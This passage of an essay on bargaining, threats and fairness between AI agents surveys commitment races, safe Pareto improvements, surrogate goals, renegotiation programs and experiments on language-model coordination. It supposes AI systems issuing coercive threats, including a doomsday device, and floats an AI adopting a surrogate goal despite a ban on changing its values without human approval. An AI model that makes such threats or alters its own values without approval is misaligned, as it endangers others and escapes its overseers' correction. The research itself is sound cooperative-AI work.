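So far we have assumed that the other side knows about the policy and responds sensibly. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, questions this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He argues that making fair demands and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts this policy or the others adjust their demands to it. But people who use the policy deliberately don't adjust to others' demands, because doing so would invite exploitation. An opponent can reason the same way, commit to a large demand and ignore everyone else's policy.

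Demanding an unfair share could be rational for a proposer who expects people to surrender. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game thinks that one responder in ten accepts anything and the others follow the table. If he demands $9, he expects $9 from the pushovers and about $5 from the rest, or $5.40 overall. To deter him, the others would have to accept less than 51 per cent of the time instead of 56 per cent. If he thought that half of all responders were pushovers, the others would have to accept less than 11 per cent of the time. Responders can't see what the proposer believes, so they don't know how often to refuse.

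An opponent may also decline to take part in a scheme like Yudkowsky's. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down and doesn't much mind a conflict. If Clippy agrees to the descending lists, Friendly will know that the worst conflict is ruled out and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise to demand no more from those who take part than from those who don't, but then it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had opted out.

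Defenders of the policy reply that Clippy may be able to read Friendly's code and see that a large demand will fail, or may know from experience that most others accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni answers that this argument works just as well in reverse: if Friendly can see that Clippy has committed to a large demand, it has a reason to give in. Another defence is that committing early gains nothing, because the responder can apply the same probabilities whenever the demand was made. Responders therefore needn't panic when someone commits first, but an opponent who wrongly expects them to panic may still commit.

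Refusal could still prevail, because all the potential victims of a threat would benefit if people knew that victims never gave in, and so they have a reason to support each other. DiGiovanni expects clever agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more kinds of opponent will accept a fair demand than a greedy one, but he objects to the claim that they are sure to avoid it. He and his critics disagree mainly about what opponents are likely to believe, and more game theory probably won't settle that question.

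### Committing without looking

Bob could avoid a clash by finding out what Alice wants before he commits himself. DiGiovanni's later essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why he might not. Suppose Alice and Bob are AI systems that bargain by submitting programs, and Bob can read Alice's program on a server before choosing his own. Alice has a good reason to include a clause that raises her demand if Bob looks, because someone who looks first is probably planning to adjust to what he finds.

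Suppose looking would leave Bob with a poor deal worth 3 (the numbers are again invented). If he commits without looking, he gets 6 if Alice's demand fits with his and loses 2 in a fight if it doesn't. He expects to do better this way if he thinks the chance of a fit is above 5/8.

Bob could instead submit a program that opens with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands clash. But Alice can add another clause that demands more from any program that backs down. Each therefore has a reason to ignore the other, and they may end up like Schelling's buyer and seller, whose letters committed them to incompatible prices. This is often called a commitment race, because each side wants to commit before it learns anything that would make it give way.

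Some writers think that a sufficiently thoughtful agent doesn't have to race to commit first. It can wait and then do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, without letting what it has learned since weaken its position. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent stupid commitments, such as those made before anybody had thought of an obvious compromise. But two agents who both refuse to be swayed by each other's demands still face a game of Chicken, in which each will go straight if it expects the other to swerve.

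Perhaps Alice and Bob could predict each other well enough to avoid this. DiGiovanni doubts that their past behaviour would be a good guide, since most of it will come from situations with much less at stake. If they reason in much the same way, each might predict the other by introspection, but DiGiovanni thinks rational agents probably fall into several groups, each with its own way of reasoning. A fight is therefore possible, though not inevitable, even between intelligent agents who can make binding promises.

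### A cheaper fight

If nobody can guarantee that demands will be compatible, it makes sense to limit the damage when they aren't. Two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war. They would have to agree on the odds, but not on who deserves the land or who is threatening whom.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in 2022 under the name "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have bargained without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows why this matters with an example in which Alice and Bob can either play Chicken or receive $5 each. We can't tell which is better for them unless we know how they would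 play Chicken. Alice and Bob may themselves disagree about which is better, since each may expect to win.

The approach is to find another game that the players would play the same way but with better results. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Original game: Bob dares | Original game: Bob swerves | New game: Bob dares | New game: Bob swerves |
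|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

In the original game, Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and him nothing. He never would, because swerving always gives him more. But conceding produces the largest total, so they agree to play a symbolic game on paper first and base their real actions and payments on its result. If Alice dares and Bob swerves on paper, he concedes in reality and she pays him 3, which gives (5, 3). If both dare on paper, they randomize between a real crash and both swerving, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash, which gives each of them −2 on average.

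Every payoff in the new game is halfway between the old payoff and 5, so whichever move was better before is still better now. If Alice and Bob play the new game the way they would have played the old one, at least one of them gains in every case and neither loses, even if they disagree about how the old game would have gone.

One reason to keep some risk of a crash is that making a fight less harmful can lead to more fights. Suppose A and B in the earlier example each lost only 1 in a fight instead of 5. B would then rather fight than give up 2 once, and A would press the demand whenever he thought the chance of B yielding was above one third, instead of 71 per cent. The parties therefore have to keep the incentives the same, as in the new game of Chicken, or commit to bargaining as though the fight were still as bad as before.

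Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found a way to replace a crash with a peaceful outcome that leaves the players just as badly off. Suppose Bob can't concede, so every outcome except a crash gives the players a total of 6, while a crash gives them −18. If both choose to dare, they take one of the peaceful outcomes instead and pay 24 to an outsider, divided so that each still ends up with −9. Before they play, they sell the right to receive this payment. If each player dares one time in six, the right is worth 24 ÷ 36, or two thirds, and they share the proceeds. They must not make any other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making it more likely that both dare. The buyer must also have no influence over how they play.

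An earlier form of the idea changes what a party cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year. Suppose an agent who is afraid of being shot also comes to hate being hit by a water pistol, and gives in equally often to either threat. If a threatener would lose slightly less by using the water pistol, he will threaten that instead. He gets his way about as often as before, but when the agent refuses, he sprays it with water instead of shooting it.

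People can't easily choose to hate water pistols, but developers might be able to give an AI system such a goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) examines how to do this in practice with agents built on large language models. A surrogate goal wouldn't save the sleeper any money, because the racketeer would keep coming back, and would only give him quieter nights when he refused to pay.

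### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies parties who bargain through programs that can read each other's code. In its example, Alice and Bob have AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. This could easily happen if each assistant expects the other to give way.

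A renegotiation program first works out what both sides' original programs would do. If they would clash, it proposes a better outcome, such as the third slot, and carries it out if the other program proposes the same one. Otherwise it sticks to the original plan. Alice's demand stays the same, and she treats anyone who won't renegotiate as she would have before. Using such a program therefore can't leave her worse off, as long as she is certain that nobody will punish her for being willing to renegotiate.

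But Alice and Bob may want to fall back on different outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it looks much like the bargaining problem Alice and Bob started with. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each side name a set of acceptable outcomes. Alice can safely include the third slot because it gives Bob 1, no more than he would have got by agreeing to her favourite slot. Bob can include it for the same reason. Like Yudkowsky's scheme, this lets them do better than fighting without rewarding either for being stubborn.

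Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, this guarantees each of them at least as much as they would get from the efficient agreement they like least. The guarantee is useful only when conflict would be worse for them than that agreement. In the game of Chicken in the table, both would get at least 1, the payoff for swerving when the other dares, instead of −9. But when two people divide $10, each person's least favorite efficient agreement gives them nothing, which is also what they get without a deal.

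### Reasons to turn it down

The Center on Long-Term Risk has made these arrangements a research priority. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, it held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make such arrangements more likely to be used. In April it published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. In one of the agenda's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands an equal share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they would make the same demands and still fail to agree, but would then struggle for control without the device.

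Each side may have reasons to decline the arrangement even if both would be better off under it. Someone who knows that a failed negotiation will end mildly may ask for more. The agenda considers two rules to prevent this. Under "participation independence", Alice makes the same demand whether or not Bob joins the arrangement. Under "foreknowledge independence", she makes the demand she would have made if she had known in advance that he wouldn't join. Suppose Alice always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded only 50 if she had known that Bob would stay out. She satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If Bob stays out, the extra 10 points could start a real fight. The agenda leaves open which rule is necessary.

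Bob might also stay out and press Alice harder because she has joined. The guarantee assumes that he won't, on the grounds that Alice can offer her fallback only to those who don't press her harder for using it, so Bob would lose the benefit. But Bob may be afraid to study Alice's program closely, for the same reasons he avoided looking at her demand, and may judge her only by whether she takes part. According to the agenda, one of the published programs also makes its fallback offer without this condition, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't confirmed it.

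The selection problem also gets worse as the arrangements become more flexible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine moves per player and looked for safe improvements. They found many more when the players could pay each other. But the players can then also argue about how to divide the gains, and choosing between improvements tended to become harder.

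The parties must also be able to trust each other's programs. Participation independence is a claim about what Alice would have done if Bob had stayed out, which he can't observe. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rest on commitments the other side can check afterwards. These are easier to verify, but Bob still can't learn from them how Alice chose her original demand. A surrogate goal might do better, if Alice's developers can show that they installed it and then left all the bargaining to her.

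In that case, it matters whether the AI gets its surrogate goal before or after its demands are set. An AI that already has the goal will set its demands knowing that a failed threat will hurt something it cares about. If the developers choose the demands first and add the goal later, they can be reckless, since they don't care about the surrogate themselves. A company could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. A ban on AI systems changing their own values without human approval is a sensible precaution, but it would stop a system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. The agenda therefore proposes testing whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such options.

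The agenda gives single combat as a historical precedent. Two armies can save many lives by letting one champion from each side decide the battle. But the losing side then has to go home with its army intact, and it will be tempted to fight anyway.

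## Can a shared line hold between agents with different values?

Two armies that settle a battle by single combat want opposite things, but they can still agree about what the result means.

Agents with different values may have different goals, follow different principles for sharing what they gain by agreeing, or classify acts differently, so that one sees an attack where the other sees ordinary business. Different goals need not prevent a shared line, but different principles and classifications can.

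### Different goals

If one of Friedman's farmers keeps sheep and the other grows grapes, they can accept the stream as a boundary as easily as two shepherds could, and they have more to trade. Treutlein analyses gains from trade between agents who can't communicate. Suppose two agents in different places each care only about their own goal, and an agent that spends a share *s* of its resources on a goal produces √*s* for that goal. If each agent spends everything on its own goal, each goal gets 1. If each splits its resources equally between both goals, each goal gets √½ from each agent, or about 1.41 in total. Both agents do 41 per cent better, whereas two agents with the same goal would have nothing to trade.

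The gain depends on what the agents believe about each other. If each kind of agent thinks only a quarter of the others are of the opposite kind, the best even-handed deal has each spend a tenth of its resources on the other's goal. Both then gain only about 5 per cent.

Treutlein also proves that the agents can't reach an efficient result unless they all pursue the same weighted mixture of their goals, so they have to choose the same weights. They could simply rescale everyone's goals to a common range and add them up, but he points out that this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. They need a principle for choosing the weights, and they may not share one.

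### Different principles and classifications

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that an outcome one agent considers fair may look like exploitation to another, even if both know all the payoffs. For example, one agent may use Nash's product rule while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got.

Suppose two firms can have ten tonnes of free grain if they agree how to divide it. The larger firm could use all ten tonnes, but the smaller one has room for only five. Nash's rule gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the larger firm 6⅔ and the smaller one 3⅓, two-thirds of what each could use. If each firm insists on the rule that favours it, they ask for 11⅔ tonnes between them and get nothing. Each firm thinks the other is demanding 1⅔ tonnes too much.

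Agents can also share a principle but disagree about which acts it covers. For example, a drowning man and a passer-by from different countries might both apply Nozick's test to a fee for a rescue and reach different answers.

A line that doesn't depend on shared values would have to follow something that very different agents could all recognise. Friedman, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the philosopher David Gauthier have each proposed a possible basis for such a line.

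### What each party can control

A person can move his own arm just by deciding to, while anyone else has to overpower him, threaten him or find some other way. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, Friedman calls a person's body his natural property because he can control it much more easily than others can. A gun is also natural property if only its owner knows where it is hidden. Land is too, to some extent, if a person knows it well enough to defend it. Friedman regards these as facts about technology that would hold even without laws or morals.

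Two strangers with no common language would soon notice that each controls his own arms, and they would have a practical reason to start bargaining from that fact. Friedman argues that a rule giving each person the right to his own body works better than one giving each the right to the other's, partly because it is much easier to enforce. Such rules happen to match his libertarian ethics, but he admits that his moral judgements may be rationalisations of the world he lives in.

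Natural property doesn't extend very far beyond the body. A gun stops being natural property when an enemy finds it. Friedman also counts believable threats among the ways to control another person's body, and a ruler with many soldiers may be able to make such threats very easily. In the trumpet case, natural property doesn't distinguish the hobbyist from the racketeer, since each controls their own trumpet more easily than the sleeper does. If the air at 3 a.m. belonged to whoever could most easily control what happened in it, it would belong to the trumpeter.

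### Boundaries as a fallback

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, starts from a weakness in bargaining theory. Nash's rule needs a disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, but a negotiator can depend on his only if something protects it. If he can go home when talks fail, he knows roughly what he will have, unless the other side can follow him and burn his house down. Critch thinks that social norms against threats and meddling simplify bargaining by giving people somewhere safe to return to. He suggests using the boundaries of living systems, such as bodies, homes and state borders, to choose disagreement points.

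*«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a layer through which all influence between an inside and an outside passes. Someone who knew the state of the layer would learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. "Directed" means the definition separates influence coming in, through what the system perceives, from influence going out, through what it does. "Approximate" allows for leaks, since real boundaries such as skins and walls are imperfect.

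An observer could look for such a layer by measuring what affects what, without knowing what the creature inside wants. Critch therefore thinks different parties can agree on boundaries more easily than on preferences. That seems right for animals and houses, but it is less clear for computer programs that can read each other's code. A program's goals might be readable in its code, while the program runs on machines in several countries.

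The bigger problem is harm that crosses a boundary. If talks fail, the hobbyist plays his trumpet and the sound comes through the sleeper's wall. If noise counts as a violation, the disagreement point is silence, and the sleeper owes him nothing. If it doesn't, the disagreement point is a month of trumpet playing, and Nash's rule gives him $70. An observer can measure how much sound gets through the wall, but can't determine by measurement how much should count as a violation. Cooking smells and light from windows cross boundaries too.

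Parties can also do serious harm without crossing a boundary. When the United States puts a tariff on Canadian goods, it controls what enters its own territory, but the European Union's law would count some tariffs like this as coercion. A fallback based only on boundaries would let a country close its market for any reason, including to make another country repeal a law.

It is also unclear which boundary to use. People live inside households, towns and countries, all of which have boundaries of some sort. Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh could point to the boundary of their community, and Azerbaijanis to that of their state. The definition doesn't depend on how land was acquired, so a conqueror who builds a good wall around stolen land gives it a boundary too. Critch offered the proposal as research ideas, without a bargaining formula, so it is hard to say how many of these problems a finished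 version could solve.

### Gauthier's baseline

Gauthier asked how much of morality people would accept if they cared only about themselves. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), his bargainers know their own talents and advantages and may be indifferent to each other, but he doesn't let them bargain from whatever they have managed to seize. Their starting positions must obey a rule he calls the Lockean proviso, which says roughly that nobody may worsen another's situation except to avoid worsening his own. Someone's situation is worsened if he is worse off than he would have been had the other person not been there.

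Under this rule, pushing a man into a pond worsens his situation, but failing to rescue him doesn't, because he would have drowned anyway. Two castaways may each take as much wild fruit as they can, since either would have had all of it if he had been alone. But if one of them plants a vegetable garden, the other may not take the vegetables, because they wouldn't exist without the gardener.

Here is how the rule handles some earlier cases.

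| Act | Does it leave the other worse off than if he were alone? | Would refraining leave the actor worse off than if he were alone? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The racketeer plays his trumpet | Yes | No | No |
| The hobbyist plays his trumpet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man strikes a customer | Yes | No | No |
| A baker throws away a loaf the customer wants | No | No | Yes |
| A player rejects $4 out of $10 in the ultimatum game | No | No | Yes |

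These are the answers most people would want. The CoCo and ROSE values had to treat the baker and the violent man alike because their payoffs were identical. Gauthier can separate them because he also asks what would have happened if the other person were absent. His rule also lets the player hold out for a fair share, even though holding out counted as a threat under the mutual-harm test. Any agent can ask how well it would have done without the other, whatever its goals are.

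It is often unclear, though, what one party would have had if the other had never existed. Nobody knows what Canada's economy would look like without the United States. Argentina might have had the Falklands if Britain had never existed, and Britain would certainly have kept them if Argentina had never existed, so the islands are rather like the wild fruit, which either side may grab. Gauthier's baseline stops people from profiting by predation, but two parties who dispute who owned something first won't agree on which of them is the predator.

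A strong party may also see no reason to accept the baseline. Suppose a strong man would gain 5 by robbing a weak neighbour and 2 by trading fairly with any one person (the numbers are invented). If nobody else is around, he does better to rob. Gauthier answers that others won't cooperate with a known predator. If two other traders would both refuse to deal with a robber, the strong man gains 6 by trading honestly with all three people, so he leaves his neighbour alone. But if one of the traders thinks he was only collecting a debt and keeps trading with him, robbery brings him 7. For the loss of trade to deter him, the onlookers therefore have to share the line too.

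This reasoning does not protect a person who has nothing to trade and no friends with anything to trade. The strong man may also ask why he should keep to a bargain that never took place. Someone might have promised to give up sugar for life in return for a million dollars, but if nobody offered him the money, he has no reason to do so. Gauthier replied that following the terms people would have agreed to brings society closer to a voluntary association, but that would appeal mainly to people who already want to live in one.

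### Programs trained with different principles

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied what might happen if companies separately trained bargaining programs with different principles of fairness built in. They represented each principle by a welfare function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for both players together. In one of their games, two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

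| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Someone who wants the largest total payoff would choose Bach, which gives 5, while someone who wants to help the worse-off player would choose Stravinsky. Nash's product rule selects a coin toss between the two concerts, because its average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have the largest product. All three choices are efficient, and a respectable principle supports each.

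If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, the players would have less to argue about, because the game would be symmetric and every impartial welfare function would accept a coin toss. Some demands also have no impartial justification. If the possible outcomes were (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer (1, 11), but no impartial welfare function would choose it.

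The experiments used four games. Two were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were a repeated version of the concert game and a game in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins can be collected only by both players together, and others only by the player of the matching colour. Collecting the joint coins produces the largest total payoff but benefits one player more. A program that gives weight to equality will therefore let the disadvantaged player take some coins alone.

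The programs learned by one of two methods. One takes into account how a program's moves will change what its partner learns. The other, a kind of tit-for-tat, learns a plan that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from it. Programs trained separately generally cooperated in the versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the other two games, they did slightly worse when they had the same welfare function and much worse when they had different welfare functions.

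In the concert game, the tit-for-tat programs could not respond to a partner with a different principle, so the two kept choosing different concerts. In the coin game, the programs sometimes classified a partner's attempt to make the rewards more equal as cheating and punished it, because they could not distinguish the partner's impartial principle from greed.

Stastny and colleagues then gave some programs a set of acceptable principles. If such a program detects that its partner is following a different principle from the set, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles. The next table gives the scores for the coin game, where 1 means that the players did as well as possible by at least one principle and 0 means that cooperation failed completely.

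| | Second player wants the largest total | Second player also values equality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player wants the largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First player also values equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First player accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players had different principles, cooperation broke down in only one of the two possible pairings. In that pairing, each player probably had the principle that favoured it, and in the other, each had the principle that favoured its partner. The score in the failed pairing rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player became flexible, and to 0.91 when the first player did instead.

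A program that accepts either principle will end up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. In the concert game, a flexible first player whose partner accepts only Stravinsky gets 2 instead of 4. Inflexible programs can also do badly against each other. Suppose the first player follows a plan for Bach and the second a plan for Stravinsky, and that no one can do better by departing from either plan. The first player can't get more than 2, since that is the best anyone can do against the Stravinsky plan, and the second can't get more than 1. Renegotiation programs would guarantee them these same amounts under favourable assumptions, but without renegotiation both may get nothing.

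The experiments showed that clashes of this kind can happen, but not how often they would in practice. The researchers chose the principles themselves and discarded some training runs in which programs learned the wrong principle or became incompetent. In the coin game, the other learning method produced mostly egalitarian programs, so it was a weak test. The programs also knew each other's payoffs exactly. They were small networks that learned a single game from scratch, whereas agents built on today's language models have already been trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness and property. If those agents were trained on much the same text, they may be more likely to agree.

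### Will capable agents agree anyway?

Some people expect advanced agents to settle on similar norms of fairness whatever they have read. They argue that if two agents reason in the same way, one that is considering a greedy demand should expect the other to be considering it too. Each can then treat its own choice as strong evidence of what the other will do, and both will do better by choosing a fair demand. They also argue that agents whose ideas of fairness clash with everyone else's will lose deals, so over time others will stop copying them, much as Friedman expects inefficient customs to disappear.

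DiGiovanni objects that agents can share a theory of rational choice without sharing what he calls a decision procedure, the whole process from their evidence to a choice. They may describe the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the full calculation is too long. Even if they match in all these ways, they may have learned different facts before committing themselves. He therefore expects them to fall into clusters that can't predict each other well. If three clusters contained 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all agents, two agents meeting at random would share a cluster only 46 per cent of the time.

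The symmetry argument is strongest when the agents' positions mirror each other, as in the easier version of the concert game. It is weaker when one of them gains more from Bach, because "make the fair demand" doesn't specify which demand is fair. Two agents might reason identically about a situation they describe the same way, but the sleeper and the hobbyist have good reasons to describe theirs differently.

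Selection doesn't guarantee a shared rule either. Opposite rules about ownership can be equally stable, as in the Hawk-Dove game, so populations that develop separately may end up following different ones. Something like this happened in the concert game. When Stastny and colleagues ran the same learning method on this game several times, each pair of programs learned to cooperate, but different pairs settled on different efficient outcomes. Programs from different pairs then often failed to coordinate. The disagreement came from chance events during training, which suggests that agents can end up with different norms even if they share a culture and a designer.

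Agreeing on a formula may not be enough, because agents who all use Nash's rule still need a disagreement point, and Treutlein leaves that choice open. If they choose the outcome where each agent acts in its own interest, a problem can arise with three or more agents, because cooperation between two can harm a third. Treutlein shows that there may then be no agreement that leaves everyone better off than the disagreement point and that no group would gain by abandoning.

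I think DiGiovanni's case is more convincing, at least for agents that develop separately and meet only when the stakes are high. Agents that interact frequently have time to learn each other's habits, and selection could act over their repeated interactions. His argument doesn't show how many clusters there would be, and if nearly all agents fell into one, the disagreement would hardly matter.

### What language models find conspicuous

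Experiments with language models give some evidence about clusters. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had several possible answers, and the instructions were either to pick any answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to choose the same answer as an unseen partner.

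Models agreed with each other more than people did when picking an answer without trying to coordinate. When trying to coordinate, the models did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham. The Nottingham participants used several kinds of cue, while the models tended to choose the most central option. The models did badly where the conspicuous answer depended on subtle cultural knowledge.

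More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote long justifications and then chose something like the first item on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Models from the same family coordinated much better than a mixture did, as we would expect from DiGiovanni's clusters. But simply asking for the answer with the most cultural relevance to humans also helped the mixture, and the models then did as well as people or better. Asking for the answer that would stand out most to humans made little difference.

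These scores mainly measure how often models match one another, which they could do without matching people. The main comparison used mostly open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the models seem to share many focal points, and a single instruction can move them towards new ones. Two companies that give the same model different instructions might therefore create a new disagreement.

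Aharon and colleagues also tried a bargaining game in which two players on a board each assign several disks to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disk, its new owner gets its value. Otherwise, both lose a fifth of that value. Models played against choices that students had made in an earlier study. The larger of two versions of one model did about as well as a simple strategy that gives every disk to the nearer player. It averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 32.0. The smaller version also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged only 18.8.

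The larger model seems to have followed a line close enough to the students' for both sides to do well. This resembles the bargaining experiments in which people used nearness to settle who owned what. But it is only weak evidence about coercion, because neither player could threaten the other, and each lost only a small part of a disk's value in a dispute over it.

Models that can talk sometimes fall back on equal shares even when these suit neither side. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes negotiations in which models needed shared resources for different projects. In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both models asked for the same amount of a resource, and nearly half of those rounds had a worse outcome than was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for equal amounts most often, in 15.9 per cent of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7 per cent. The equal requests may have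 been a symptom of poor communication rather than its cause. The models could have asked what the other's project required, but they often chose an equal split instead.
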